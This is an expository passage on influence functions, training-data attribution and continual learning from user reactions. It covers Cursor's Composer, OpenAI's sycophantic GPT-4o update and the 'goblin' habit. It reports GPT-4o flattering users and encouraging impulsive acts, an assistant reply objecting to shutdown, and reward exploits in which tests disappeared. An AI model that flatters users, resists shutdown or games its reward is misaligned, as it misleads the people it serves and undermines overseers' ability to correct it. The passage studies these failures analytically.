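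Removing one example from billions is a much smaller step, but the formula has other problems. For a model with a trillion weights, the Hessian would have a trillion times a trillion entries, so some researchers ignore it and compare gradients directly, while others use K-FAC, which approximates it separately for each layer. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the error, and developers usually stop before that.

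In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied a refined version of K-FAC to models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one test, they looked for the training passages that most influenced an AI assistant's reply objecting to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages merely shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, they included a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer seems lonely, and a story about someone close to death in a desert.

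The influence was usually spread over many passages. Grosse and colleagues also warned that they had searched only a fraction of the training text and had studied models before fine-tuning, although the assistant was fine-tuned. They accepted that for neural networks the method poorly matches the effect of real retraining and instead approximates the answer to a narrower question about small changes near the trained weights.

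Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked influence functions against models trained with and without particular data. For one grammatical pattern, they trained one model on all the data and another on the same data without the sentences containing words like "himself". They looked for test cases in which only the first model preferred the correct sentence, such as "The boy hurt himself" over "The boy hurt herself", which suggests that it had learned the difference from the removed sentences. They then tested whether influence functions pointed to those sentences.

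The examples with high scores were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact in question, and the results varied with the method and the task. The models were small, trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite a study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential only 30 to 55% of the time. Not all of these misses are errors, because a document can influence an answer without stating it. But someone looking for the cause of a fault could not rely on the highest-ranked documents.

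*From Reweighting to Rewriting (2026)* notes that influence estimates can correspond only weakly to what happens when someone removes or reweights training examples. Different methods can also give different results. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods (2026)* warns that a company acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports its claims about the data, much as a lender could choose a convenient reference applicant.

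In Cursor's loop, users' reactions also affect later training data, which the formula treats as fixed. If Monday's reactions make Composer ask more questions, users on Tuesday see more questions and fewer edits, and Tuesday's training data changes too. Influence methods also have a shorter record in reinforcement learning. *Learning from the Right Rollouts (2026)*, which uses them to filter out a language model's poor practice answers during reinforcement learning, describes this stage of training as a critical gap in earlier work.

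OLMoTrace, which searches training text for exact matches, would be little help here. The interactions consist largely of Composer's own output, so a match might only show that the model had written the same text before. The new information is whether the user accepted the output, and a text search does not use that.

A better method would be to return to the checkpoint before the change, leave out a suspected group of interactions, such as all those in which a test disappeared, and train again. Engineers would need several runs with and without the group, because training varies by chance. If the deletions appeared only in runs that included the group, that would be strong evidence that the group caused them. Repeating the original training of a large model would cost far too much, but a single update is small enough to repeat. The method could usually trace the deletions only to a group,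 since removing one interaction from thousands of similar ones would change almost nothing.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI had to trace a change in behaviour after updating GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night to limit it. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

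OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. In a later account, it said the update had combined several changes, including some that involved user feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

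A small increase in the weight given to users' ratings can make training favour flattery over honesty. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If ratings count for 30% of the total, the honest answer scores 7.1 and the flattering one 6.9. At 40%, the honest answer scores 6.8 and the flattering one 7.2.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and used words such as "may" and "likely". It reasoned from the changes it had made to which ones could have had this effect, but it did not say in either post that it had retrained the model without the new reward. A full test of the three changes would mean comparing eight combinations. The explanation is plausible, but such an experiment would have provided stronger evidence.

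The failure of the tests is better documented. The automated tests generally gave good results, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. None of the release tests measured flattery. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results, a decision it later called wrong. The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied on users' approval, which the new reward had also encouraged. Cursor's measures have a similar weakness, although users have a firmer reason to object to code that fails to run than to a compliment.

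Frequent updates would have made the withdrawal harder. OpenAI took about three days to recognise the problem. On a five-hour cycle, it could have released 14 more versions by then, all descended from the faulty one and trained on reactions to it. The company would have had to discard them all or find out which had inherited the fault. OpenAI now treats such behaviour as a possible reason to block a release, and it promised to explain known limitations even for small updates.

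### Tracing a habit to a reward

A year later, OpenAI traced a less harmful habit with better evidence. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%.

The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4. Staff found that ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate in other responses. They then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creatures. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers that mentioned creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

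That reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from one setting to the other. It also found creature words in text used to train GPT-5.5, and explained that answers a model writes during training can become examples for later training, which can strengthen a habit.

This trace is convincing, even though it doesn't identify a particular user or conversation. OpenAI identified a reward, showed that it favoured the words, and followed their spread over time. However, the trace doesn't include an experiment in which OpenAI trained the same model without the reward. The search took months, and GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so staff had to add an instruction to the company's coding tool to suppress the habit. Cursor's two exploits were also traced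 to reward rules. For models that learn from use, records of every reward rule and when it changed may therefore be more useful than a list of influential users.

### Models that learn while they answer

Some researchers want models to change their own weights more directly. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT had a model read a passage, write its own training notes and update its weights from them. It then answered 47.0% of questions about the passage correctly without seeing it, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But accuracy on earlier passages fell as the researchers applied more updates in a row. This is catastrophic forgetting, a long-standing problem in which new training overwrites what a network had learned. An update on one subject can therefore make a regulator's test results on an unrelated subject out of date.

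*Titans*, a design that Google researchers published at about the same time, has a memory component whose weights change as the model reads, with larger changes for more surprising text. If the component starts from the same weights for every document, an investigator with the starting checkpoint and the text could recompute the changes, apart from rounding differences. Composer's updates are harder to reconstruct because they combine many people's reactions and remain in the model for all users.

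Products use such methods mainly by frequently retraining a shared model. In 2025, Jackson and colleagues described Cursor's approach as unusual and wrote that most other providers released a new model only every few months. The method is becoming easier to copy. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide from the reinforcement learning software project RLinf, shows developers how to build a similar loop. The loop counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, so the model is also trained on rejections recorded when a programmer was merely interrupted, for example by a phone call.

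Cursor was also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations and types of work. These would mean many more versions to record, and they would be hard to test at small customers, like the local versions of a medical device.
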